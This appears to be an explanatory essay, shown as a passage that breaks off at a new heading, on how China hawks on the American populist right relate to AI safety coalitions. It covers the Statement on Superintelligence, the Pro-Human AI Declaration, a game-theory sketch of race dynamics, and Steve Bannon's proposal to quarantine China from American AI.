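# China hawks on the populist right and international cooperation on AI

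## Who on the American right fears AI, who fears China, and why the two can conflict

In the United States, some of the strongest political support for limits on advanced artificial intelligence comes from the populist right, conservatives who see politics as a conflict between ordinary citizens and elites, including large technology companies. Many of them are nationalists, and many support President Donald Trump. AI safety advocates, who campaign to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, have sought allies on the populist right. These advocates worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every mental task, and some of them want an international ban on building it.

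Many populists are also China hawks, who see the Chinese Communist Party as a central threat and prefer pressure to accommodation. This makes them awkward allies for supporters of an international ban on superintelligence. Chinese laboratories could carry on if the United States stopped alone, so a ban would require a deal with Beijing and a way to check that Beijing keeps it. A person can believe that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, that America cannot safely stop by itself, and that Beijing breaks its promises. Someone who holds all three beliefs has few options: accept a treaty with very strong checks, hold China back through trade policy while slowing down at home, or give up and race. People on the right choose differently, and the effect of an alliance with them depends on which option they choose.

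### Four camps

The summary of *AI loses a Dallas debate*, a September report by Smith (2026), states that "frontier technology is dividing the right". Observers draw the dividing lines in different places. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, separated sceptics from techno-optimists and put most elected Republicans in a large, persuadable middle that usually sides with the optimists. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, by Mitchell (2026), counted four coalitions, including a pro-family group concerned with children and human dignity. On China, the camps that matter most are the technology industry's allies, the national-security hawks in Congress, the populist critics of AI, and the dealmakers around Trump.

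The technology industry's allies want the United States to build AI quickly and win a race with China. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar". They favour light rules and a federal law that would stop states from writing their own, and they answer critics by arguing that limits on American AI would let China win. When New York's governor halted new data centers for a year, a White House official complained in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China". Hausenloy (2025) called this use of China a shield against regulation. The charge has some merit, because some in this camp, including Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced AI chips to China, as The American Conservative pointed out.

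The hawks in Congress take the rivalry more literally. Their institutional base is the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, set up in January 2023. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traced their distrust of China to its espionage, including the breach of the federal government's personnel office, and to worries about stolen intellectual property, provocations in the South China Sea, the oppression of the Uyghurs and Beijing's tolerance of Russia's war in Ukraine. She also thought that the most committed hawks tended toward paranoia, and that politicians rarely spelled out what they feared from a China equipped with AI.

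Hausenloy divided China hawks into those who would "Accelerate America" and those who would "Obstruct China" on AI. Accelerating hawks want to cut permits and regulation, and the most extreme want a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Obstructing hawks want national-security tests of AI systems and want to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Hausenloy argued that a person's choice between the two depends on how dangerous they think advanced AI is in itself, since beating Beijing would do little good if America then lost control of the winning system. This makes obstructing hawks the more natural partners for AI safety advocates, though they may lack the influence to get their policies adopted. Leicht, an analyst of AI politics, wrote in late 2025 that the national-security community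 had fallen far out of favour with the administration, which was resisting tighter controls on exports to China.

The populist critics have the widest range of opinions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, fears what he calls "technofeudalism", the rule of wealthy technology owners over ordinary Americans. He also wants decoupling, or cutting trade, investment and research ties with China, and has his own plan for shutting China out of American AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri talks mostly about workers and children. In a June 2026 speech, which his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), he said that decisions about AI would "go far beyond questions of economics or policy". But he has also written bills to separate American AI from China's, and he told Mitchell that anyone who wants to beat China should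 constrain its use of American technology.

Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (enhancing humans with technology), seems much less focused on Beijing. He told Mitchell that the states should "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI, that culture would do more than politics to settle the matter, and that a coalition of left and right might form. Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, a group that protests against data centers and campaigns for an "America First AI policy". Allen and Kremer see a mostly domestic adversary, while Bannon suspects that the "Broligarchs" and the Chinese Communist Party are working together. He told Mitchell that the Broligarchs were trying to persuade Washington that it could safely give the Party the whole AI ecosystem.

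Observers disagree about how much power the populists have. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House, and conservative outlets have disowned the group. An opinion piece in The Jordan Times, *Who will win the MAGA crown?*, argued that Bannon's personal influence had receded. Leicht argued that the populists should still be taken seriously because the technology camp has money and expertise but few voters in the states that decide elections, while jobs populists and Christian conservatives bring blocs of those voters. He said the technology camp does well on issues that few voters notice, and that it backed off in July 2025 when a proposed moratorium on state AI laws became a public fight it looked likely to lose.

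A last group, the dealmakers around Trump, sees AI mainly as something to sell. Leicht described a foreign policy in which American data centers are built in the Emirates and world leaders hurry to sign technology deals with the president. He thought Huang had great influence in the Oval Office because so much of the stock market depends on Nvidia. Trump repeats the race argument and has warned on social media against losing AI to China. But The American Conservative found that his views on AI were not deeply held and could change, and he has met Xi Jinping twice in 2026. This camp is perhaps the least interested in AI risk itself, though it is the most comfortable bargaining with Beijing, and any agreement would first need a president's signature.

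Some people belong to two camps. Sacks was a technology investor who made trade policy, and Hawley is both a populist and a hawk. This overlap makes the alliance hard to judge. A safety advocate who works with Hawley on protecting jobs also strengthens a senator who wants to cut China off, and his positions on jobs and China may have opposite effects on the prospects for an international agreement.

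### The National Conservatism conference of 2025

The populists' differences became public in September 2025 at the fifth National Conservatism conference (NatCon) in Washington, the annual meeting of the nationalist wing of American conservatism. Vice President JD Vance spoke at NatCon before he became a senator. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller put registration at about 1,200, including many administration staff, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025). According to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, nearly half of the panels dealt explicitly with technology, and almost all the speakers were suspicious of the industry.

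Several of them had rejected the race argument. Michael Toscano, who runs a programme on technology and the family, summarised the government's case for speed as "We must beat China and grow the economy". He objected that beating China on those terms would require Americans to give up everything, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren". Toscano does not deny that China is a threat, but he does not accept that the threat obliges American families to put up with such losses.

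Miller called for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, with treaties and the will to enforce them. He answered the objection that China would build it instead by saying that the two countries were "racing off a cliff". He argued that an American superintelligence would ruin what Americans value, that a Chinese one would take power away from the Chinese Communist Party, and that Xi might be open to persuasion on that point. Once both governments saw this, he said, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. A nationalist audience was unlikely to hear a much clearer case for an agreement with Beijing, and Miller reported good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media.

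Bannon, by contrast, told the same conference that a global war had already begun and that America's main task was to contain China, with everything else a sideshow. According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), he wanted a "hard decouple starting tomorrow morning". Senator Jim Banks of Indiana spoke of voters who wanted Washington to "stop selling out to China". Bannon also criticized the AI industry in his closing remarks. He compared AI to a "bottomless pit" and said he did not want people in Silicon Valley making decisions for the American people, and Nguyen recorded that the crowd burst into applause. The excerpts of Senator Josh Hawley's speech that his office released as *ICYMI* (2025) cover lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, and the place of humans beneath God, but do not mention China.

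The same audience applauded people who would negotiate with Beijing and people who would break with it, united by a dislike of Silicon Valley. That dislike is a real basis for domestic regulation but a weak one for foreign policy. It can also extend to safety advocates. Miller listed "Rationalists", a community that has produced much of the early work on AI risk, among the worshippers of a machine god. Kaj Sotala objected in a comment on the published text that listeners who agreed with the talk would discount the people who had thought longest about technical safety and governance. Miller replied that many in that community were naive and that bad actors in the industry were manipulating them.

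The conference audience was friendly to AI's critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also spoke there and gave an optimistic account of AI as a tool for science, which he posted on Hyperdimensional as *coming in for a landing*. He was in a small minority at the conference, but the government's position was closer to his. Three months later Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, over the protests of Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.

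### Why fear of a rival makes restraint harder

Race dynamics occur when each rival speeds up and takes less care because it expects the other to do the same. A small table from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, illustrates this with invented numbers. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The table shows the payoffs to one country, and the other faces the same table.

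| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Holding back earns it 4 rather than 3 if its rival also holds back, but racing earns it 2 rather than 0 if its rival races.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains itself. The average payoff is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for racing. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

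Suppose a government comes to fear its rival more, so that holding back while the rival races looks like subjugation rather than a loss of position, and the value of that outcome falls from 0 to −4. The expected value of restraint is now 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, while that of racing is still 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if the chance that the rival restrains exceeds 6/7, about 86 percent. A government that puts the chance at 75 percent would restrain under the first table, where restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, but race under the second, where restraint is worth only 2. Its choice changes because its fear has grown, even though the rival has done nothing new. The rival is making the same calculation, so it will notice that its opponent has become harder to reassure and lower its own estimate of the chance that the opponent restrains.

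Hausenloy described how this could happen. A Manhattan Project for AI would draw in the American military and perhaps the National Security Agency's data. Beijing would see the project as a threat to its existence and feel compelled to match it, and Washington would then take that response as proof that China was racing.

Populist anger lowers the payoffs for racing, because voters may punish a government for siding with AI companies. If it takes one point off each racing payoff, so that 3 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 1, the original threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/3. With both the greater fear and the angrier voters, restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent, which is slightly worse than the original threshold. An alliance that combined populist votes and hawkish fear in these proportions would not help restraint, though with slightly different numbers it could help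 or hurt. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, can also lower the threshold. If early warning of cheating raises the payoff for restraining while the other country races from the original 0 to 1.5, the threshold again falls to 1/3.

Much of the disagreement on the right is about the payoffs. Someone who believes that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world will not accept a payoff of only 3 for racing while the other side holds back. If that payoff is 5, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so no amount of trust will help. Miller may be wrong in the opposite direction. He treats every outcome in which anybody races as a catastrophe, say −10, which makes restraint the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will also hold back. His conclusion that nobody would be tempted to cheat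 follows from those payoffs, but it requires both governments to believe that racing leads to catastrophe and that the catastrophe is close. A government that thinks it is years away will still see something to gain from racing a little longer.

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, though American policy comes out of a fight among at least four camps and private companies do most of the building. It allows each country one move, whereas governments watch each other and adjust, so a small step can test the other side's intentions at little risk. It offers only two choices of pace, though pace is a matter of degree. It gives both countries the same payoffs, though the leader gives up more by stopping and the country behind may suspect that a pause would keep it there. It also omits third countries and any way for one side to directly limit the other's ability to race, which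 is what the obstructing hawks propose. They would say that China's good faith matters less if it cannot get the chips.

### Four questions about an alliance

The first question about any joint effort between safety advocates and the populist right is whether it strengthens the motive to race. An ally who describes China as an enemy at war with America makes losing to China look worse, and the technology camp can use that description to argue for speed. But people like Toscano are telling conservatives that beating China does not justify everything, and they can say so without seeming sympathetic to Beijing. Hawks who slow China down may also make the race less urgent at home.

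An AI agreement with China is politically risky for the American president who signs it. Kuntz observed that politicians of both parties fear the label "soft on China". If safety advocates help build up figures who apply that label to any bargain, they make the agreement they want harder to sign. If those same figures endorse a bargain, signing becomes easier, because few people could accuse Bannon or Hawley of softness. The alliance could have either effect, depending on what the partners have agreed about China, if they have discussed it at all.

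The alliance between people who fear AI and people who fear China could make Beijing less willing to cooperate, or more. Chinese officials may read a call for AI limits differently when it comes from people who also demand decoupling. They may conclude that the limits are meant for China while America keeps the technology, and see little reason to accept inspections. Hawks reply that governments rarely give up an advantage unless pressed, so pressure may bring Beijing to negotiate. Both effects are plausible, and they can occur together.

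The strongest argument for the alliance is that it adds support for limits at home. Mitchell quoted Tim Estes, who estimated that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings make up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. Estes founded a company that makes AI tools for children's safety, so he has an interest in a high figure. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece hostile to the idea of a race, cited a 2026 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centers in their area. But people who oppose a local data center may not support a treaty on superintelligence, and Leicht warned safety advocates against reading too much into their new allies' proposals. He argued that senators risk little by proposing strict bills while someone else governs, and that a movement that helps populists gain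 power because of their present, incidental commitments may see them drop those commitments when their incentives change.

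## What the joint statements against superintelligence say about China

Neither the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 nor the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 mentions China, any other foreign country, or a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, organised both. Steve Bannon, who wants a hard break with China, signed both documents. So did Susan Rice, a Democrat who was Barack Obama's national security adviser and who agrees with Bannon on little.

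### One sentence with several meanings

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. In a paragraph of context above that sentence, the *Statement* blames "many leading AI companies" for trying to build superintelligence within a decade, and lists dangers from economic obsolescence and lost freedom to national security risks and human extinction.

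The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also listed the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early Trump supporter, and two prominent conservative media figures, Bannon and Glenn Beck. CBS News described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as the organisers' attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

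The sentence does not specify who should impose the prohibition, or where. It could mean an act of Congress or a treaty. Bannon could sign it with an American ban in mind, alongside separate measures to keep China from building superintelligence. The signatories did not agree that it was a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the release, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation, told its readers that the signatories wanted a "global halt".

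China matters much more on Turning Point's reading than on Russell's, because a country can require safety measures for its own products without other countries' agreement, as it does with medicines. Many signatories probably never had to choose between these readings, because the sentence is compatible with both.

The two conditions for lifting the prohibition raise similar questions. The institute did not explain whether a scientific consensus has to include Chinese scientists, or whose public has to be persuaded. Its evidence of public opinion was an American poll in which 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* broke this down into 30 percent who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34 percent who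 wanted proof of safety first. (Transformer disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.) A comparable poll would be hard to run in China, where people have good reason to be careful about what they tell a pollster, and the Communist Party could announce that the public approved.

The institute also defined superintelligence in two ways. In the Statement's context paragraph, it is AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the press release, it is AI that outperforms them on "most". The difference matters little in a petition, but it could determine which systems the two countries may build under an agreement with Beijing.

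The people quoted in the release who have worked on defence and foreign policy did not mention China either. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council, came closest to an international argument when he called advanced AI "a common challenge for all of humanity". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, made an argument that a conservative can accept without first settling on a China policy. He wrote that prudence requires people to listen when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, and he described superintelligence without safeguards as possibly the ultimate human hubris.

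### The Declaration and the meeting in New Orleans

People could sign the Statement without meeting each other, but the Declaration took several workshops. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reported that the participants wrote it at in-person meetings and that the coalition then gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute's page for that meeting, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives the dates as 26 to 28 January, but *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) placed it early in the month and counted about 90 people in a Marriott hotel. According to the part of Nguyen's article that the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reposted, guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, and conservative academics found themselves next to union representatives.

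The result was 33 principles under five headings, on human control, concentrated power, family and childhood, liberty, and the accountability of companies. The principles range from labels on AI-generated content to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Four of them bear directly on the most powerful systems:

- AI must have off-switches.
- Developers must not design AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
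- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development if it is not obvious that humans can control them.
- Governments should prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support.

The wording of the last principle differs slightly from the Statement's. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the Statement has "will be done". The drafters may have meant nothing by the change, but it alters the condition. If scientists worked out a safe method but expected a careless laboratory, in China or California, to ignore it, the Declaration's scientific condition would be satisfied and the Statement's would not. Whether superintelligence will be developed safely depends on how developers behave, so anyone who takes the Statement's wording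 literally has to consider laboratories abroad.

The Declaration uses the word "race" for competition among companies. The institute's preamble describes a "race to replace" humans, first as counsellors and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. In Washington, the race usually means the one between the United States and China. Describing a race among companies gives conservatives a way to oppose racing without first having to argue that China is harmless. But it does not address the concerns of someone who believes that both races are under way.

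Two phrases come close to addressing foreign policy. The preamble lists national security among the things at risk, and one principle requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests". A hawk can take "authoritarian" to mean the Chinese Communist Party, while some of the progressives who signed might think first of their own government. Both can support the principle without agreeing on what the word refers to.

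Hardin's list of endorsers included Bannon, Beck and Moore alongside Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Declaration's website has since listed more than 900 individual signatories and 313 organisations. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". That is true of the 33 principles but much less true of foreign policy. By the time of the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Bannon was proposing to cut China off from American AI, while Sanders had joined Representative Greg Casar in a bill that points toward a treaty.

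### Did silence hold the coalition together?

An obvious explanation for the omission is that the organisers could not have kept the group together if they had brought up China. Some evidence supports this. AIChief, summarising Nguyen's reporting, wrote that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had invited Joe Allen, the *War Room* contributor, and that Allen was surprised by how quickly the participants agreed. Even the least popular position in the Declaration had the approval of 94 percent of those present. A text with that much support is unlikely to include a sentence about China that Bannon's allies and progressive Democrats would argue over.

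Signatories also did not have to agree with every word. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, the institute is the sole author of the preamble, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. When the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted more about workers, it published a supplementary statement with eight policies. A hawk or a treaty campaigner could presumably have done the same about China.

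The organisers had guests who could have written on the subject. They included Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, Philip Reiner, whose organisation works on nuclear stability and export controls, and a co-founder of AI Safety Asia who works on cross-border governance. The omission therefore looks more like a choice than an oversight, although the choice may have been about scope and not about China in particular.

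However, no organiser or signatory quoted in these accounts gave coalition unity as the reason, and there are more ordinary explanations. A one-sentence statement has room for very little. The Declaration was aimed at American voters and lawmakers, and the institute promoted its message with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, suggested that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. An organisation that wanted a popular movement had good reason to write about children and work rather than inspections of Chinese data centers.

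In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter that, according to Fortune (2026), called for tools, developed with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. So a short public appeal can mention other countries. The signatories had much in common professionally and did not need to include Bannon, which makes the coalition explanation more plausible. But a single comparison cannot prove it, and people who build AI may just be more likely to think about verification.

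The left and right have signed common principles, but Humans First shows how fragile their cooperation can be even when China is not the issue. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), it held a meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026 to show that its cause was nonpartisan. Allen represented Trump's movement, and the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer. She said the left and right have different vocabularies and work in "completely different" ways.

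Bannon's audience had also heard the coalition described as groups with separate concerns. The Daily Signal's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* recounts Elizabeth Mitchell's appearance on *War Room*, where she told him that three of the groups she identified on the right had united against the technology industry's accelerationists. She named Chinese influence in AI as the concern of only one of them, the national-security group. On this account, the groups need only a common opponent to unite. But Bannon belongs to both the populist and the national-security groups, so he is unlikely to leave the issue of China to others.

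### What conservatives wrote when they wrote alone

On 15 May 2026 Humans First sent Trump an open letter asking for an executive order on the most powerful AI models. More than 60 people signed, including Bannon, Kremer, Geoffrey Miller, Michael Toscano, around three dozen church leaders, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. With few progressives to accommodate, the signatories were freer to discuss China.

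More than 60 MAGA allies asked Trump to require testing and government approval of AI before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quoted their comparison with nuclear systems and aviation, and their warning that AI can now, or soon will, help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. Gizmodo quoted their concern that reckless deployment could harm the country's own military. None of the published passages names China.

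The nearest thing to a comment on China was an accusation against American companies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported a complaint that some firms had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. This makes foreign rivals a reason to control AI companies, whereas the race argument uses them as a reason to leave the companies alone. It is a clever way to turn conservative suspicion of China into support for regulation at home. It also leads easily to a ban on selling to China, but offers no obvious reason to sign an agreement with Beijing.

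The signatories also accepted part of the government's case, agreeing that America should lead the world in AI innovation as long as it innovated responsibly, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race through light regulation. Because both sides want America to lead, they are left arguing about whether testing would slow it down. An international agreement might require America to give up some of its lead, and the letter's supporters had not prepared anyone for that.

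Trump had met Xi the week before the letter, and said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Washington Examiner's report on the letter, *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). A sentence supporting such talks from Bannon and dozens of pastors would have given Trump some protection from criticism on the right, but none of the published passages contains one. The signatories may have finished the text before the meeting, or they may have seen no reason to encourage talks that many of them would have distrusted.

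The letter's signatories did not get what they wanted. Trump had planned to sign an order on voluntary testing, which was weaker than their demand, but he backed out on 21 May, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Fortune (2026) attributed the reversal to technology billionaires and reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. Trump signed an order in June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasised cyber defence and keeping the United States the global leader.

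The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, welcomed the June order in language that Humans First could have used. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, Mahmood (2026) wrote that the "America First AI Agenda" required "complete AI dominance", and he praised voluntary, timely testing. Kremer's group also calls its policy "America First", but it concludes that companies need government permission, whereas AFPI wants America to dominate. Because the slogan can support either conclusion, it gives safety advocates little protection when someone brings up China.

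The group has also been attacked over its origins. Its parent project received early money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He is associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long financed AI safety. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the group of repackaging a regulatory programme to sell to the right. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that it had taken none of his money. Whatever its merits, the accusation would be more damaging if the group were also campaigning for a treaty with China, because critics could then claim that liberal donors had paid conservatives to promote a deal with the Communist Party.

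### A narrow demand or a common foreign policy

The case for the narrow demand is fairly strong. The United States can carry out most of the 33 principles whatever China does, including punishing companies that endanger children, making developers liable for harm and testing chatbots before release. A dispute over foreign policy would put these measures at risk for an agreement that the coalition has no power to negotiate. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the Humans First letter would change much by itself, but he told WCBM that an organised coalition that can fund candidates and talk to church groups has many other places to apply pressure.

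Saying nothing about China may also be better than saying what the coalition would agree on. If Bannon had helped write a paragraph about China in 2026, the paragraph might well have called for decoupling, and Chinese officials would have had reason to read the whole Declaration as a plan to hold their country back. The actual text contains nothing that would offend them. They might even conclude that some Americans would support restraint, and become slightly more willing to consider it themselves.

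These arguments do not work as well for the prohibition on superintelligence. It is the one demand in both documents that a rival's behaviour could defeat, so opponents will ask about China immediately. The signatories have no common answer, so each gives his own, and the best-known populist among them has the largest audience. The coalition also loses the chance to find out early whether its members could support any agreement. If a treaty is already before the Senate when they discover that they cannot, it will be much too late to look for other allies.

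The signatories may be able to add a short demand, without setting out a foreign policy, that any prohibition apply to China as well as the United States and that each side be able to check the other. Hawks who distrust Beijing would want the checks, and treaty supporters would want the prohibition to bind both countries. Some populists would probably agree, since Miller had already called for treaties in front of a nationalist audience. Bannon's response would help show whether he wants every country to stop or wants to shut China out while keeping America's options open, since the second aim would give him a much stronger reason to refuse.

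Such a sentence would probably lose some signatures on both sides, because some hawks believe that no inspection can be trusted and some progressives would dislike singling out China. The organisers have reason to think the loss would be too great, since the coalition's breadth gets it attention. But their polls provide little evidence on this question. In March 2026, 69 percent of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 80 percent preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. The Declaration's website presents that choice without mentioning a foreign rival. Opponents of a prohibition will certainly mention one, and a poll that did so first would give a better idea of how much of the support would survive.

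## Steve Bannon's proposal to cut China off from American AI

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered supporters of its Declaration in Washington for a day of speeches called the Pro-Human Assembly. The Declaration does not mention China, but the two best-known speakers did. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, while Steve Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to cut China off from American AI.

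### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute had invited speakers who rarely share a stage. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed among them Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic over safety; Republican senator Marsha Blackburn; teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten; the archbishop of San Francisco; and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported an audience of nearly 300. The previous weekend, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development, and on the Monday Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX".

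"When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders told the audience (Stan, *Hit the brakes*, 2026). He asked Trump to use a summit with Xi the following week to agree on a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A bill he was preparing with Representative Greg Casar had the same aims. Sanders had been arguing for cooperation since at least April, when he brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the danger. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described this as a break with both parties and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

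Bannon shared Sanders' contempt for the technology companies. "We're not doomers," he said, but he would not give their leaders carte blanche. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that he wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party that same day, and then turn to domestic regulation. The quarantine would cover chips, including smuggled ones, any exchange of technology or knowledge, and people. "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China," he said.

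Bannon gave more detail the next day in an NPR interview, *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He wanted regulation and some slowing down, but no halt to American development. He was suspicious of the companies that were suddenly asking for rules, because rules could protect the largest laboratories from competitors and let them pass financial risk to the public. He said he and Trump would "have to disagree" about Trump's refusal to regulate.

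The plan combines two older complaints. At the National Conservatism conference a year earlier, Bannon accused the American ruling class of a "Faustian pact" that had enriched both China and the technology oligarchs, according to *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It 'Existential' Threat* (Stepman, 2025). In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he complained that the oligarchs were using the claim that China is ahead to escape antitrust action and to ask for a $500 billion bailout. On his account, the same companies arm China and then cite China as the reason to leave them alone. He can therefore be one of the most hawkish figures on the right and still reject an AI company's argument that the US must race China.

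### Two conclusions from one premise

Bannon's case for the quarantine has four steps:

1. Chinese AI depends on American technology. "We give them everything," he told NPR.
2. If Washington cuts off the chips, the models and the expertise, Chinese AI stalls.
3. With no rival close behind, the United States can "take our time".
4. Washington uses that time to build a regulator, perhaps like the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the American nuclear programme from the army after the Second World War.

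Because he thinks Congress is too slow, he wants the president to act by executive order in the meantime.

The argument is politically useful because it answers the objection that usually ends this debate among Republicans. Speaker Mike Johnson had told CNN a few days earlier that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". Other critics of the industry tend to reply that the race is not worth winning, or that China might agree to stop too. Bannon can agree that America must not fall behind and argue that it will not if it stops helping China. This allows conservatives who would never trust Beijing to support regulation.

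If the quarantine has to come first, however, regulation has to wait until somebody decides that China is far enough behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian described asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and the policies she looked at suggested that a bigger lead was always better. She warned that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Bannon's call for immediate executive action reduces this risk if the order also covers American companies. An order that covers only Chinese companies would give the accelerationists half of what they want and get Bannon nothing in return.

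Casar starts from almost the same premise as Bannon but argues for pausing the most advanced American development. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models," he said at a Politico event in mid-September, as MeriTalk reported, so a pause would "slow China down as well". He wanted to pair the pause with an enforceable and verifiable treaty, and he thought that American restraint would show Beijing that Washington was serious about a deal. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, said at the same event that it was naive and dangerous to expect China to copy American restraint out of altruism. That is a fair objection to the signal Casar hopes to send, but his claim about training doesn't depend on Beijing's goodwill. If Chinese developers learn from American models, a pause would leave them with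 less to learn from.

The two proposals partly undermine each other. Casar is counting on Chinese developers' dependence on American models, which means an American pause would slow them too. If Bannon's quarantine worked, it would end that dependence, and a pause would no longer slow them. A pause would also take time to have an effect. A Chinese laboratory several months behind could keep learning from existing American models, and would close most of the gap before it ran out of material. Casar can accept that because he wants a treaty by then, but Bannon could not, because he expects no treaty.

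Both depend on the claim that China relies heavily on the United States, and there is now a fair amount of evidence to test that claim.

### How far behind China is

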